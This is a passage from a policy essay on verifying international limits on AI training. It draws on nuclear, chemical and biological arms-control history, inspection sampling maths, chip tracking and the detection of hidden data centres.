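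Such a body doesn't have to wait for a treaty to enter into force, and it needs no vote in the US Senate. Checking whether a country has adopted a standard is also easy, because laws are public. It is much harder to see from abroad whether companies obey those laws, and Trager would rely partly on data from cloud providers and on agreements with leading developers.

The task force is powerful largely because the United States controls access to dollars, which banks badly need. In AI, the United States would be the country whose laws most needed to change, which weakens the comparison with banking. Trager thinks Washington and Beijing would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. That seems optimistic, since the present American government has rejected international schemes of any kind. Still, little would be lost if a standards body failed, and a successful one would give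 treaty negotiators agreed definitions and a list of which governments can regulate their own companies.

### Everyone at once

Negotiations at the United Nations include every capable state from the start. Palacio (2026) argues in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* that any framework's legitimacy depends on giving frontier countries, middle powers and developing economies a voice. Countries may also be more willing to let inspectors enforce rules they helped write.

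Consensus and majority voting each cause problems. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so India alone could block the test-ban text there in August 1996. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority, but India still did not join. The conference that negotiated the 2017 nuclear ban could vote, so the ban's supporters did not need the nuclear powers' agreement to finish the text. In a vote of 193 states, the United States and China have about 1 percent of the votes but, on the usual figures, 90 percent of the computing power, so a text can pass easily without them and achieve very little.

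Nearly every country has already endorsed a recommendation on the ethics of AI. UNESCO's members, including China, adopted it in 2021, although the United States was not a member at the time. The official who oversaw its drafting writes in Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* that 194 states have adopted it but have applied it unevenly, especially on transparency, accountability and the rule of law. The column also describes a newer rival, a Chinese-led organisation of 38 countries that promotes cooperation on AI in the developing world, so governments that prefer a friendlier forum will be able to find one.

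A treaty can gain nearly universal membership even if only a few countries negotiate it. Twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865, and nearly every country now belongs to its successor. An AI treaty could begin the same way, with a small group writing the text and later members getting a real vote on changes to it. But the telegraph union had decades to grow, and its members lost little while others stayed outside. A group restricting AI might have only two to four years before a country with a hundredth of the necessary computing power could catch up.

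## Checking the sites that states declare

Countries that agree on limits in a hurry will still want evidence that the others are keeping to them. Treaties with inspections mostly gather this evidence in the same way. Each state files a declaration, a formal list of its relevant sites, stocks and activities. Inspectors visit to count what is there, and leave seals and cameras so that they don't have to count everything again. They return at intervals, compare what they find with the state's reports, and ask for an explanation if the two differ. These inspections cover only what a government declares, so a treaty also needs ways to look for hidden sites.

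### Keeping accounts of nuclear material

The IAEA has the most practice at this. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT has to report all its nuclear material to the agency and describe the plants that handle it. Inspectors confirm the first report by weighing and sampling the material. From then on each plant's operator keeps books, and about once a year measures everything on hand. Any gap between the books and the measurement is the material unaccounted for:

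material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000, ships 950 and finds 346 at the end. Someone may have taken the missing 4 kilograms, or the gap may come from imperfect scales and plutonium dust that settled inside equipment. At a Japanese fuel plant in Tokai, about 70 kilograms had built up inside equipment by 1994.

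The agency uses two goals to decide which gaps matter. The first, the significant quantity, is enough material for one bomb. The second, the detection time, is how soon inspectors should notice that this much material is missing. It roughly matches the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
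| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

This system works less well at large plants. The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1 percent error in measuring that amount would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The agency's plan for Rokkasho therefore adds monthly balances, instruments inside the process and a permanent team of inspectors.

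Most nuclear material is in storage, which inspectors monitor with seals and cameras. The agency's traditional metal seal has a random pattern of scratches on the inside. Technicians photograph the pattern before an inspector fits the seal, and check it against the photograph when the seal comes back to Vienna.

The accounts can expose a false declaration. In 1992 North Korea reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, in 1990. The agency's chemists measured how far the plutonium had decayed and concluded that there had been at least three occasions. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, the government refused, and the agency could not force it to comply. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal in June and left ten years later.

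### Visiting chemical plants

Inspectors under the CWC, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, have many more sites to visit but less material to weigh. Their first task was to count the weapons that states had declared and watch the states destroy them. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. Their permanent task is to inspect the chemical industry. States declare plants that handle listed chemicals, and also larger plants that make other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

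Before the pandemic, the OPCW had roughly 5,000 industrial sites to cover and carried out 241 inspections a year. About 170 of these were at the 4,300 or so plants that make unlisted chemicals, so a typical plant could expect inspectors about once in 25 years. The rules also limit disruption to companies, and a plant making Schedule 3 chemicals gets five days' notice of a visit, which normally lasts no more than 24 hours. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals together, a country receives at most three visits a year plus 5 percent of its declared plants, and never more than 20. In a country with 1,000 such plants, inspectors would visit at most 2 percent of them a year.

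No routine industry inspection is publicly known to have uncovered a weapons programme. Perhaps the visits deter cheating, or perhaps cheats use other buildings.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for inspecting declared sites. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001. Since stock counts mean little for microbes, inspectors would do better to check safety equipment, training and records of experiments. These checks would do more to prevent accidents than to stop a government determined to make weapons.

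### What random visits can catch

Suppose that states have declared 200 sites, that inspectors visit 40 of them at random each year, and that one site is breaking the rules. The chance that inspectors go there is 40/200, or 20 percent. If five sites are breaking the rules, inspectors miss all of them only if all 40 visits fall among the 195 honest sites. The chance of that is

(160 × 159 × 158 × 157 × 156) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.32,

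so they reach at least one violating site about 68 percent of the time.

| Sites visited, out of 200 | Chance of reaching the violating site if there is one | Chance of reaching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 23% |
| 40 | 20% | 68% |
| 74 | 37% | 90% |
| 100 | 50% | 97% |
| 180 | 90% | Almost 100% |

Random visits are more likely to catch a government that cheats at many sites than one that cheats at a single site. At the OPCW's overall rate of about 5 percent of sites a year, one violating plant would probably go unvisited for more than a decade. These figures also assume that inspectors recognise a violation when they see it. If they do so only half the time, a 20 percent chance of detecting a single violating plant falls to 10 percent.

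The chance of visiting a single violating site equals the fraction of sites visited, so the number of visits has to grow in proportion to the number of sites. If forty countries have 50 sites each, visiting a fifth of the 2,000 sites takes 400 inspections a year, and a 90 percent chance of reaching one violating site takes 1,800. If a team of four manages 25 visits a year, the first plan needs 64 inspectors and the second 288, about as many as the IAEA employs worldwide. The cost is affordable compared with what countries spend on AI, but it would be large for an organisation funded by its members' dues. Adding countries with little capacity would raise the cost without adding much safety.

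A treaty body can stretch its budget by visiting the largest sites every year and only a sample of the others. Cameras and tamper-proof instruments help more, because they monitor sites between visits.

### Counting chips

Inspectors cannot count AI models, but they could count the chips that supply computing power, because chips can carry serial numbers. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, calls it a category error to apply "count-and-cap" verification to a general-purpose technology like AI, and it is right about the models.

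Aaron Scher, later the lead author of the draft treaty on superintelligence, surveyed the options with Lisa Thiergart in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, because hidden data centres may be hard to detect and only a few companies make the chips. Inspectors would visit each declared site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of that work, published in March 2026, compares these visits to inspections under the START nuclear treaties and says they could begin almost immediately.

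The comparison suggests that verification methods can work, but that political support for them may not last. Under New START, the most recent of those treaties, every missile and bomber had its own identifier, the two sides exchanged data twice a year, and each could make 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Rodgers and Horschig (2026), in *Three arms control proposals for a post-New START world*, see its end as part of a shift towards a more fragmented and competitive world.

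Inspectors would not need to check every chip. The IAEA uses a simple formula to decide how many items to test in a store. If there are *N* items, *d* of them are missing or fake, and inspectors accept a chance *β* of missing the problem, they need to check about

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*d*))

items. Take a data centre that has declared 10,000 chips, and let *β* be 5 percent. If 1,000 chips are missing, checking 30 is enough. If 100 are missing, inspectors need to check about 295. If only 16 H100s are missing, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unmonitored, they need to check about 1,700. That is tedious but possible.

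Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Timing replies to several servers can narrow the location to a region without anyone visiting the site. But a government that extracted the key could send signed replies from somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that present chips are secure enough to prevent that.

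The first count of a country's chips would be the least reliable, because the country could have smuggled in chips before the treaty and left them off its declaration. Even a perfect inventory of the declared chips would not reveal them.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A full inventory shows that the chips are in the building, but not whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart propose that the data centre log what its chips do and that inspectors check the logs. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained hours are too few to have allowed a violation.

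Unexplained computation resembles the material unaccounted for at Rokkasho, because a small share of the total can be enough for a violation. Ten thousand H100s running at half their theoretical speed perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations a year. If inspectors cannot account for 1 percent of that from the logs, the gap is 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the largest training run that Scher and colleagues' draft would allow. All the chips together could perform a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days. Nuclear inspectors aim to detect missing plutonium within a month, but inspectors of this data centre would have to detect such a run within days. Annual visits would therefore be useless for this purpose, and some monitoring would have to be continuous.

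One way to check the logs is to repeat a random sample of the declared work on other machines and see whether the results match. The operator would have to hand over code and data, so both sides would need to trust the machines with their secrets. Another way is to infer the work from external measurements, such as power use. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably be difficult if a government were trying to disguise the work.

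They are more hopeful about slow cables, which the draft treaty later adopted. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. If such a group produces 100,000 pieces of text a second, at 4 bytes each, it needs to send 0.4 megabytes a second. To train a model with 100 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) jointly with other groups, it would have to exchange about 200 gigabytes at a time, which would take almost six days at that rate. The margin is large, but it shrinks as researchers find ways to train with less frequent or more compressed exchanges.

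Another proposal is to fit each AI chip with a guard, a secure second processor that can record what is in the chip's memory or control which other chips it exchanges data with. The device would destroy the chip if someone opened the casing.

| Method | What it depends on | When Scher and Thiergart thought it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips and install cameras | Access to the building | At once |
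| Slow external connections | Access, and small changes to existing equipment | Soon |
| Guard processors | Design, testing and fitting to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test one version |
| Repeating a sample of the work | A data centre that both sides trust | After years of research |
| Chips that report their location | Much better protection against tampering | After years of research |

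Most of their methods belong with the last two. They still think governments could verify many agreements soon, because inspectors with enough access can make up for missing technology. MIRI notes that the market for chips specialised in running finished models has grown since 2024. These chips would probably be poor at training, but a determined government might still train models on them, so a treaty would need chips designed to make training impossible. If a treaty also required tests of the models themselves, inspectors would face a further problem, since in 2026 AI abilities were still advancing faster than the methods for measuring them.

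*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough study of the subject, makes harsher assumptions. It assumes that developers can train large models across many small data centres at little extra cost, that better algorithms may quickly make a given amount of computation far more powerful, and that a treaty may have to cover even the secret AI work of armies and intelligence agencies. It then examines what states could verify in 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

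| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing chips, or knowledge of AI's risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

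The fourth row covers a limit on training. Harack and colleagues expect new monitoring features inside AI chips to take years, because factories must produce the new chips and customers must replace the old ones. Proving that such a feature has no hidden purpose is also hard. Nobody knows how to examine the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it. Equipment outside the chip, such as monitored network hardware, might take as little as several months to design, build and install.

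Several months looks optimistic for a whole system, and Harack and colleagues say the cost and difficulty of doing this on a large scale are unknown. Simple hardware that both sides can inspect may also be slower than the best available. Chips break often, and an inspector might have to watch every repair. The study's summary gives a few years for the full system, and even that depends on political will that did not exist when the study was published. Because latecomers might need only two to four years to catch up, governments would have to start building the equipment well before they had a treaty.

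Scher and Thiergart disagree with Harack and colleagues more about access than about technology. Much of the verification could start now if governments give inspectors free access to their data centres, but it has to wait for new equipment if they insist on keeping secrets.

### What else inspectors learn

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals rarely agree to limit arms because the inspectors needed to catch cheating would also learn things that would help their own side to attack. Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could usually do better by agreeing not to arm and letting each other check. In their view, fear of cheating does not explain why such agreements are rare, because enough inspectors could always catch it.

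In their model one state might arm and the other monitors it. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ* in each period. If it has not yet succeeded, the monitoring state notices it with probability *τ*. Let *G* be what the cheat would gain from success, compared with getting caught. Let *S* be what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving aside a small discount for the future, a deal can deter cheating if

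[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the new weapons appear or because someone notices the work on them. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

For illustration, let *λ* be 0.1, *k* be 1 and *S* be 20. If *G* is 60, monitoring has to catch cheating at least 17 percent of the time. If *G* is 110, the minimum rises to 44 percent. Inspecting 40 of 200 sites finds a single violating site 20 percent of the time, which would be enough when *G* is 60 but not when it is 110. If governments think that a secret lead in AI would be decisive, *G* is very large, and a sample of that size will not reassure them.

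More inspection raises *τ*, but it also shows the monitoring state where its rival is weak. Beyond some point, the monitoring state would do better to exploit those weaknesses, by attacking or by arming against them, so the inspected state will not allow that much inspection. A deal therefore requires enough monitoring to provide transparency, but not so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no upper limit on monitoring, and a deal would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat.

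Three historical cases support the model. The first is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had ended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the security service that protected him. That service had also hidden the weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to search its offices. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

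Between the world wars, governments limited large warships without inspections, because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide from spies. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States worried about what Japan might learn from inspections about American defences in the Philippines.

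In the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that satellites could count. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) was an exception, because those missiles moved around on trucks. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its most secret factories. It later proposed inspections at a single missile plant, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Both sides accepted this.

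The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though fear of inspectors didn't necessarily cause all of it. Coe and Vaynman believe that there would have been no war in Iraq without this fear, which is hard to accept because the US government also wanted Saddam gone. The interwar and missile cases are more convincing because the same governments made different choices as the risks of inspection changed.

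Inspections of data centres, like those of missile factories, may reveal more sensitive information than inspections of battleships. An inspector who checks a training run may also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which buildings are used for military work. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep AI data centres away from weapons sites now, before anyone has agreed to inspections. This would cost little today and could spare governments the expense of relocating facilities later.

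### Three inspections or seven

Even if governments knew these risks perfectly, they would still have to decide how much checking is enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union faced that choice in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the treaty would have let each side visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year. The United States, which had wanted about 20 in 1960, asked for seven.

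Each government chose its number by deciding how much doubt it could defend at home and how many foreign inspectors it could tolerate, not by consulting seismology. If there had been 70 ambiguous tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors had chosen at random, three inspections would have had about a 20 percent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven about 42 percent. Inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious tremors. Seven inspections would still have left considerable doubt, but even three would have been a considerable risk for anyone planning several tests.

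They also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, so the gap of four inspections was not the only obstacle. The partial ban they signed that August needed no inspectors, and both countries kept testing underground for almost three decades.

Daley expects the same argument over a limit on training. Scientists can estimate how large a secret run inspectors would miss, but politicians have to decide whether that is acceptable. Anyone who dislikes the treaty can present each imaginable way of cheating as proof that it won't work. Opponents of the test ban did this with a real technique, muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. They assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do unnoticed. Drafters could narrow this argument by writing a goal into the treaty, as the IAEA did with its significant quantities. The goal might be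 "a 90 percent chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10²⁴ FLOP within a week". Choosing the numbers would still be a political decision, but governments would have to make it only once, before the first dispute.

### Inspections that reveal only compliance

The missile sensor of 1987 suggests that states could ease Coe and Vaynman's dilemma by building equipment that checks for one thing and discards all other information. Chemical inspectors already have such equipment. When they test a sample at a plant, they can set their software to report only whether the sample contains chemicals relevant to the convention, so that the company's other products stay secret.

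The simplest alternative is a neutral third party that sees everything and reports only violations. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust it to report honestly and to keep out spies, and the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections shows that such trust can be misplaced.

Harack and colleagues would have machines do most of the work:

1. Inspectors from both sides check the hardware in a data centre. They install sensors that detect tampering but cannot read the computations.
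2. While the chips work, the equipment produces cryptographic commitments. These are short codes that fix the data without revealing them, rather like a sealed and dated envelope, and the other side keeps them.
3. Later, the inspected state sends the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides have checked and guard together. Programs there confirm that the data match the codes, then test whether the work followed the rules.
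4. Both governments learn the result, and the neutral centre deletes the data.

Some recent AI chips already have features that could support this. The second step could instead use monitored network equipment, or use both methods to check each other. If a result was unclear, a human assessor could look at the data inside the neutral centre and report only a yes or no. In the most sensitive cases, the assessor might then have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues admit would rarely be workable.

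Nobody has yet built a neutral data centre of this kind. No civilian AI data centre is thought to be safe from a serious attack by a leading cyber power. Nvidia did not design the security features of its Hopper chips (the family that includes the H100) to resist a sophisticated attacker with physical access. The scheme also works poorly for AI systems that use the internet while they work, because data can enter and leave in too many ways.

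Daley accepts the aim and says such equipment needs "filterability", which means that the evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and that the inspected state can see for itself what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Daley doubts that anyone can yet achieve this against a hostile government. An analyst who combines even a series of yes-or-no reports with satellite images, power use and job advertisements might learn how often a laboratory runs experiments. The other side can also store the reports and examine them again later with better AI.

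Daley argues that this creates a vicious circle. A government that fears such analysis hands over less information. Its rival becomes less certain, and the rival's hawks demand more intrusive checks, which makes the first government more fearful. Better AI speeds this up because it helps both inspectors looking for cheating and spies looking for secrets, so better monitoring technology can make agreement harder.

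Work on minimal disclosure, which Daley cites, has shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six narrow verification tasks. This is useful progress, but it falls far short of showing how to do so for a whole treaty system under attack by a state. Daley also proposes a more modest agreement than a cap on training. The United States and China could continue their training runs, but each would declare every run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. This would give both sides warning and reduce the temptation to cheat, since each would give up only the ability to surprise the other, but a country that expected a short lead to become permanent would still refuse.

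Even this would need equipment that both sides had tested, but testing can start before a treaty does. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. AI is changing too fast for such a long effort, so Daley suggests short rounds of trials, which countries could begin separately or unofficially, with chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists taking part. The trials would measure what each system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Speed may matter most, because inspectors cannot undo a violation once someone has trained and copied a forbidden model.

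## Finding secret programmes

Seals, cameras and neutral data centres work only at sites that inspectors know about, so a government that wants to cheat would do better to work elsewhere. Iraq and the Soviet Union both ran large secret programmes while they belonged to the treaties they were breaking, although only Iraq had inspectors in the country at the time.

### Iraq's undeclared plants

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year. They saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), these took up little more than a quarter of the site. In a video series by PNNL, an American government laboratory, a safeguards veteran recalled that inspectors came in April and November, so Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for other work in between.

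Much of Iraq's nuclear weapons work took place away from the sites that the IAEA inspected. Iraqi engineers enriched uranium mainly with large electromagnets, a method that the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as inefficient. Foreign intelligence agencies were looking for centrifuges and largely missed the electromagnetic programme. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel that the IAEA was counting. It hoped to make one bomb before anyone could react, but the Gulf War ended that plan.

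The rest was discovered because Iraq lost the war. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear material and let the IAEA dismantle any weapons programme. Iraq's first declarations left out the enrichment plants. A defector described them to American officials, and satellites photographed Iraqi crews moving large, heavy discs. In June inspectors followed a convoy out of a military base near Fallujah and photographed the magnets on the trucks while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. The next month Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme. The IAEA eventually found thirty sites with nuclear work, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Iraq had declared only one of them as holding nuclear material.

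Governments were already discussing stronger safeguards, and Mayhew (2023) credits the discoveries in Iraq with speeding this up. Until then the IAEA had mostly checked whether a state's declaration was correct. According to FDD (2021), another American think tank, the IAEA's board then decided that existing agreements also obliged the agency to check whether the declaration was complete.

In May 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. A state that adopts it reports on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to centrifuge parts, including research that uses no nuclear material. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) explains that inspectors also get short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site. The notice is usually 24 hours. They can wipe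 surfaces with a cloth and test the cloth for specks of uranium, which are very hard to remove completely.

The protocol's main weakness is that it is voluntary. In 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards had it in force, according to the IAEA. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. In 61 others it could vouch only for declared material, because it had not finished checking for undeclared activities. Iran applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016 and stopped in February 2021, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. A government with a secret programme can therefore avoid the rules most likely to expose it. An AI treaty should require access to undeclared sites in its main text, so that no country can join without accepting it.

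### A treaty without inspectors

The BWC has no inspectors. Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968, and its early drafts would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a country had used them. But the Soviet Union had long refused foreign inspections on its territory. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them, and its officials doubted that anyone could verify a ban. The Soviet Union and the United States therefore accepted a text without inspections. A party that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

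The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and in 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. These institutes and military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people and turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. Some of the scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, Soviet leaders had no good way to learn otherwise.

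The first strong sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax accidentally escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that plausible. The dispute lasted more than a decade. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin said that the military had been responsible, and two years later a team of American and Russian scientists showed that on one day in April 1979 most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound.

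By then two insiders had described the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, went to the United States in 1992. Pasechnik could explain what people did inside the buildings. Satellites had photographed some of them, but a photograph does not show whether a laboratory is making vaccines or weapons.

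Britain and the United States confronted Moscow privately and were allowed to visit several Biopreparat sites. In September 1992 the three governments agreed on further visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years over access to military laboratories, which Russia has never opened to foreign inspectors. The discovery in Iraq led to new powers for an existing inspectorate, but the BWC had no inspectorate.

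### The protocol of 2001 and the talks of 2026

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. States would have declared their biodefence programmes and high-containment laboratories, inspectors would have visited some of them at random, and any party could have requested an investigation of a suspicious site. In July the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator argued that the visits would not catch cheats but might expose secrets about American biodefence and the drug industry. This was a clear case of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Several other governments also had serious objections, but the American refusal ended the talks.

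The parties put verification back on the agenda only at their 2022 review conference, which created a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) covers the group's August session day by day. Iran and Russia had raised the most objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification, and India wanted any arrangement to treat all parties equally. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), export controls were still deeply contested. Some governments want easier access to biological equipment and materials, while others want to keep the right to refuse sales.

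By the end of August delegations had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report. The talks are further from success than that figure suggests, because the group works by consensus and any agreement on parts of the text lapses if the whole fails. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided in 2022, as warning that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding." The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and it reports to a review conference in 2027.

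Even if the session succeeded, the BWC would still have no inspectors. The draft would set up a scientific advisory body, a mechanism to help poorer countries, and another working group to discuss compliance and verification. CBW Events (2025) expected that group to report to the following review conference, due in 2032, when the BWC will be sixty years old. It expected substantive negotiations to start only after that conference.

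### Watching from outside

Governments that cannot send inspectors have to look for secret programmes from a distance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten ways of detecting forbidden AI training and unauthorised data centres by how much cooperation they need from the suspected country. National technical means, meaning a state's own satellites, signals intelligence and other outside monitoring, need the least.

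The superpowers protected these methods by treaty. In SALT I and later agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide its missiles from them. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found promises of non-interference only in treaties between two states. But the multilateral test-ban treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, also has such a clause, so a multilateral AI treaty with one would not be quite as new as they suggest.

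The clause is worth copying, but a treaty with dozens of parties could not rely on national technical means alone. Few countries have good spy satellites, and the rest would have to trust what those few chose to show them. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the Security Council with intelligence on Iraqi weapons that was largely wrong. An international body can help by buying commercial images and checking what governments send it.

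Purchases also leave traces. Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends asking their suppliers for records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. Smuggling explains part of the gap. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), court cases and press investigations document the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents to China, less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total.

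People who know about a programme can reveal what neither satellites nor sales records show. An Iranian exile group publicly disclosed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before Iran had declared it. A treaty can encourage this by requiring parties to protect whistleblowers, and other countries can offer them asylum. Inspectors could also interview researchers, though this has its own problems. A small site employs fewer people, so fewer could report it, and in a police state the risk to them and their families may be too great. Pasechnik came forward only some fifteen years after the Soviet Union founded Biopreparat.

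### How large a data centre could stay hidden

A secret data centre would be easier to find than a secret biology laboratory. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives detectability as one of the main reasons for basing verification on computing power, because large training runs need large physical sites. Almost all the electricity that the chips use turns into heat that the owner has to remove, so the cooling equipment is the best clue from outside.

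Koopmanschap and Barten calculate how this clue weakens as a site gets smaller. The last two columns of the table show how long each site would take to complete training runs of two sizes if all its chips worked together at half their theoretical speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | 6 hours | 23 days |
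| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers, which are rare on so small a building | 2 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months | 64 years |

They conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. Scher and colleagues had estimated similar odds for intelligence services. But the 10,000 figure rests largely on one test, in which a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

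Electricity records would help find secret data centres if the local power company cooperated. Unlike an office, a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But so do refrigerated warehouses, some factories and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has at least 137 such mines. A 0.1-megawatt data centre would be hard to single out by its power use, because it uses about as much as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of those.

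A government could also disguise a site or place it where people expect heavy power use. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could then fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger end would be difficult to conceal. The number of unaccounted-for chips limits such a site to about a million. The practical limit is probably well below that, because a million H100s in one place would need about 1,000 megawatts, which Epoch AI compares to the demand of a city like San Diego. A government might instead link chips spread over many small sites, which Scher and Thiergart give as another reason for tracking chips.

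Even after outsiders find a building, someone has to go inside to learn what its chips are computing.

These estimates affect where a treaty should set its limit. If it bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a site just large enough for satellites to find would need about eight months to break the rule, which gives other governments time to notice. If it bans runs above 10²⁴, as Scher and colleagues propose, a 1,000-chip site that looks like a hospital could break it in about three weeks. The stricter limit therefore depends much more on tracking chips from the factory. Better algorithms will weaken both limits. If they cut the computation needed to a third each year, then after two years the 1,000-chip site could match today's 10²⁶-FLOP models in under nine months instead of six years.

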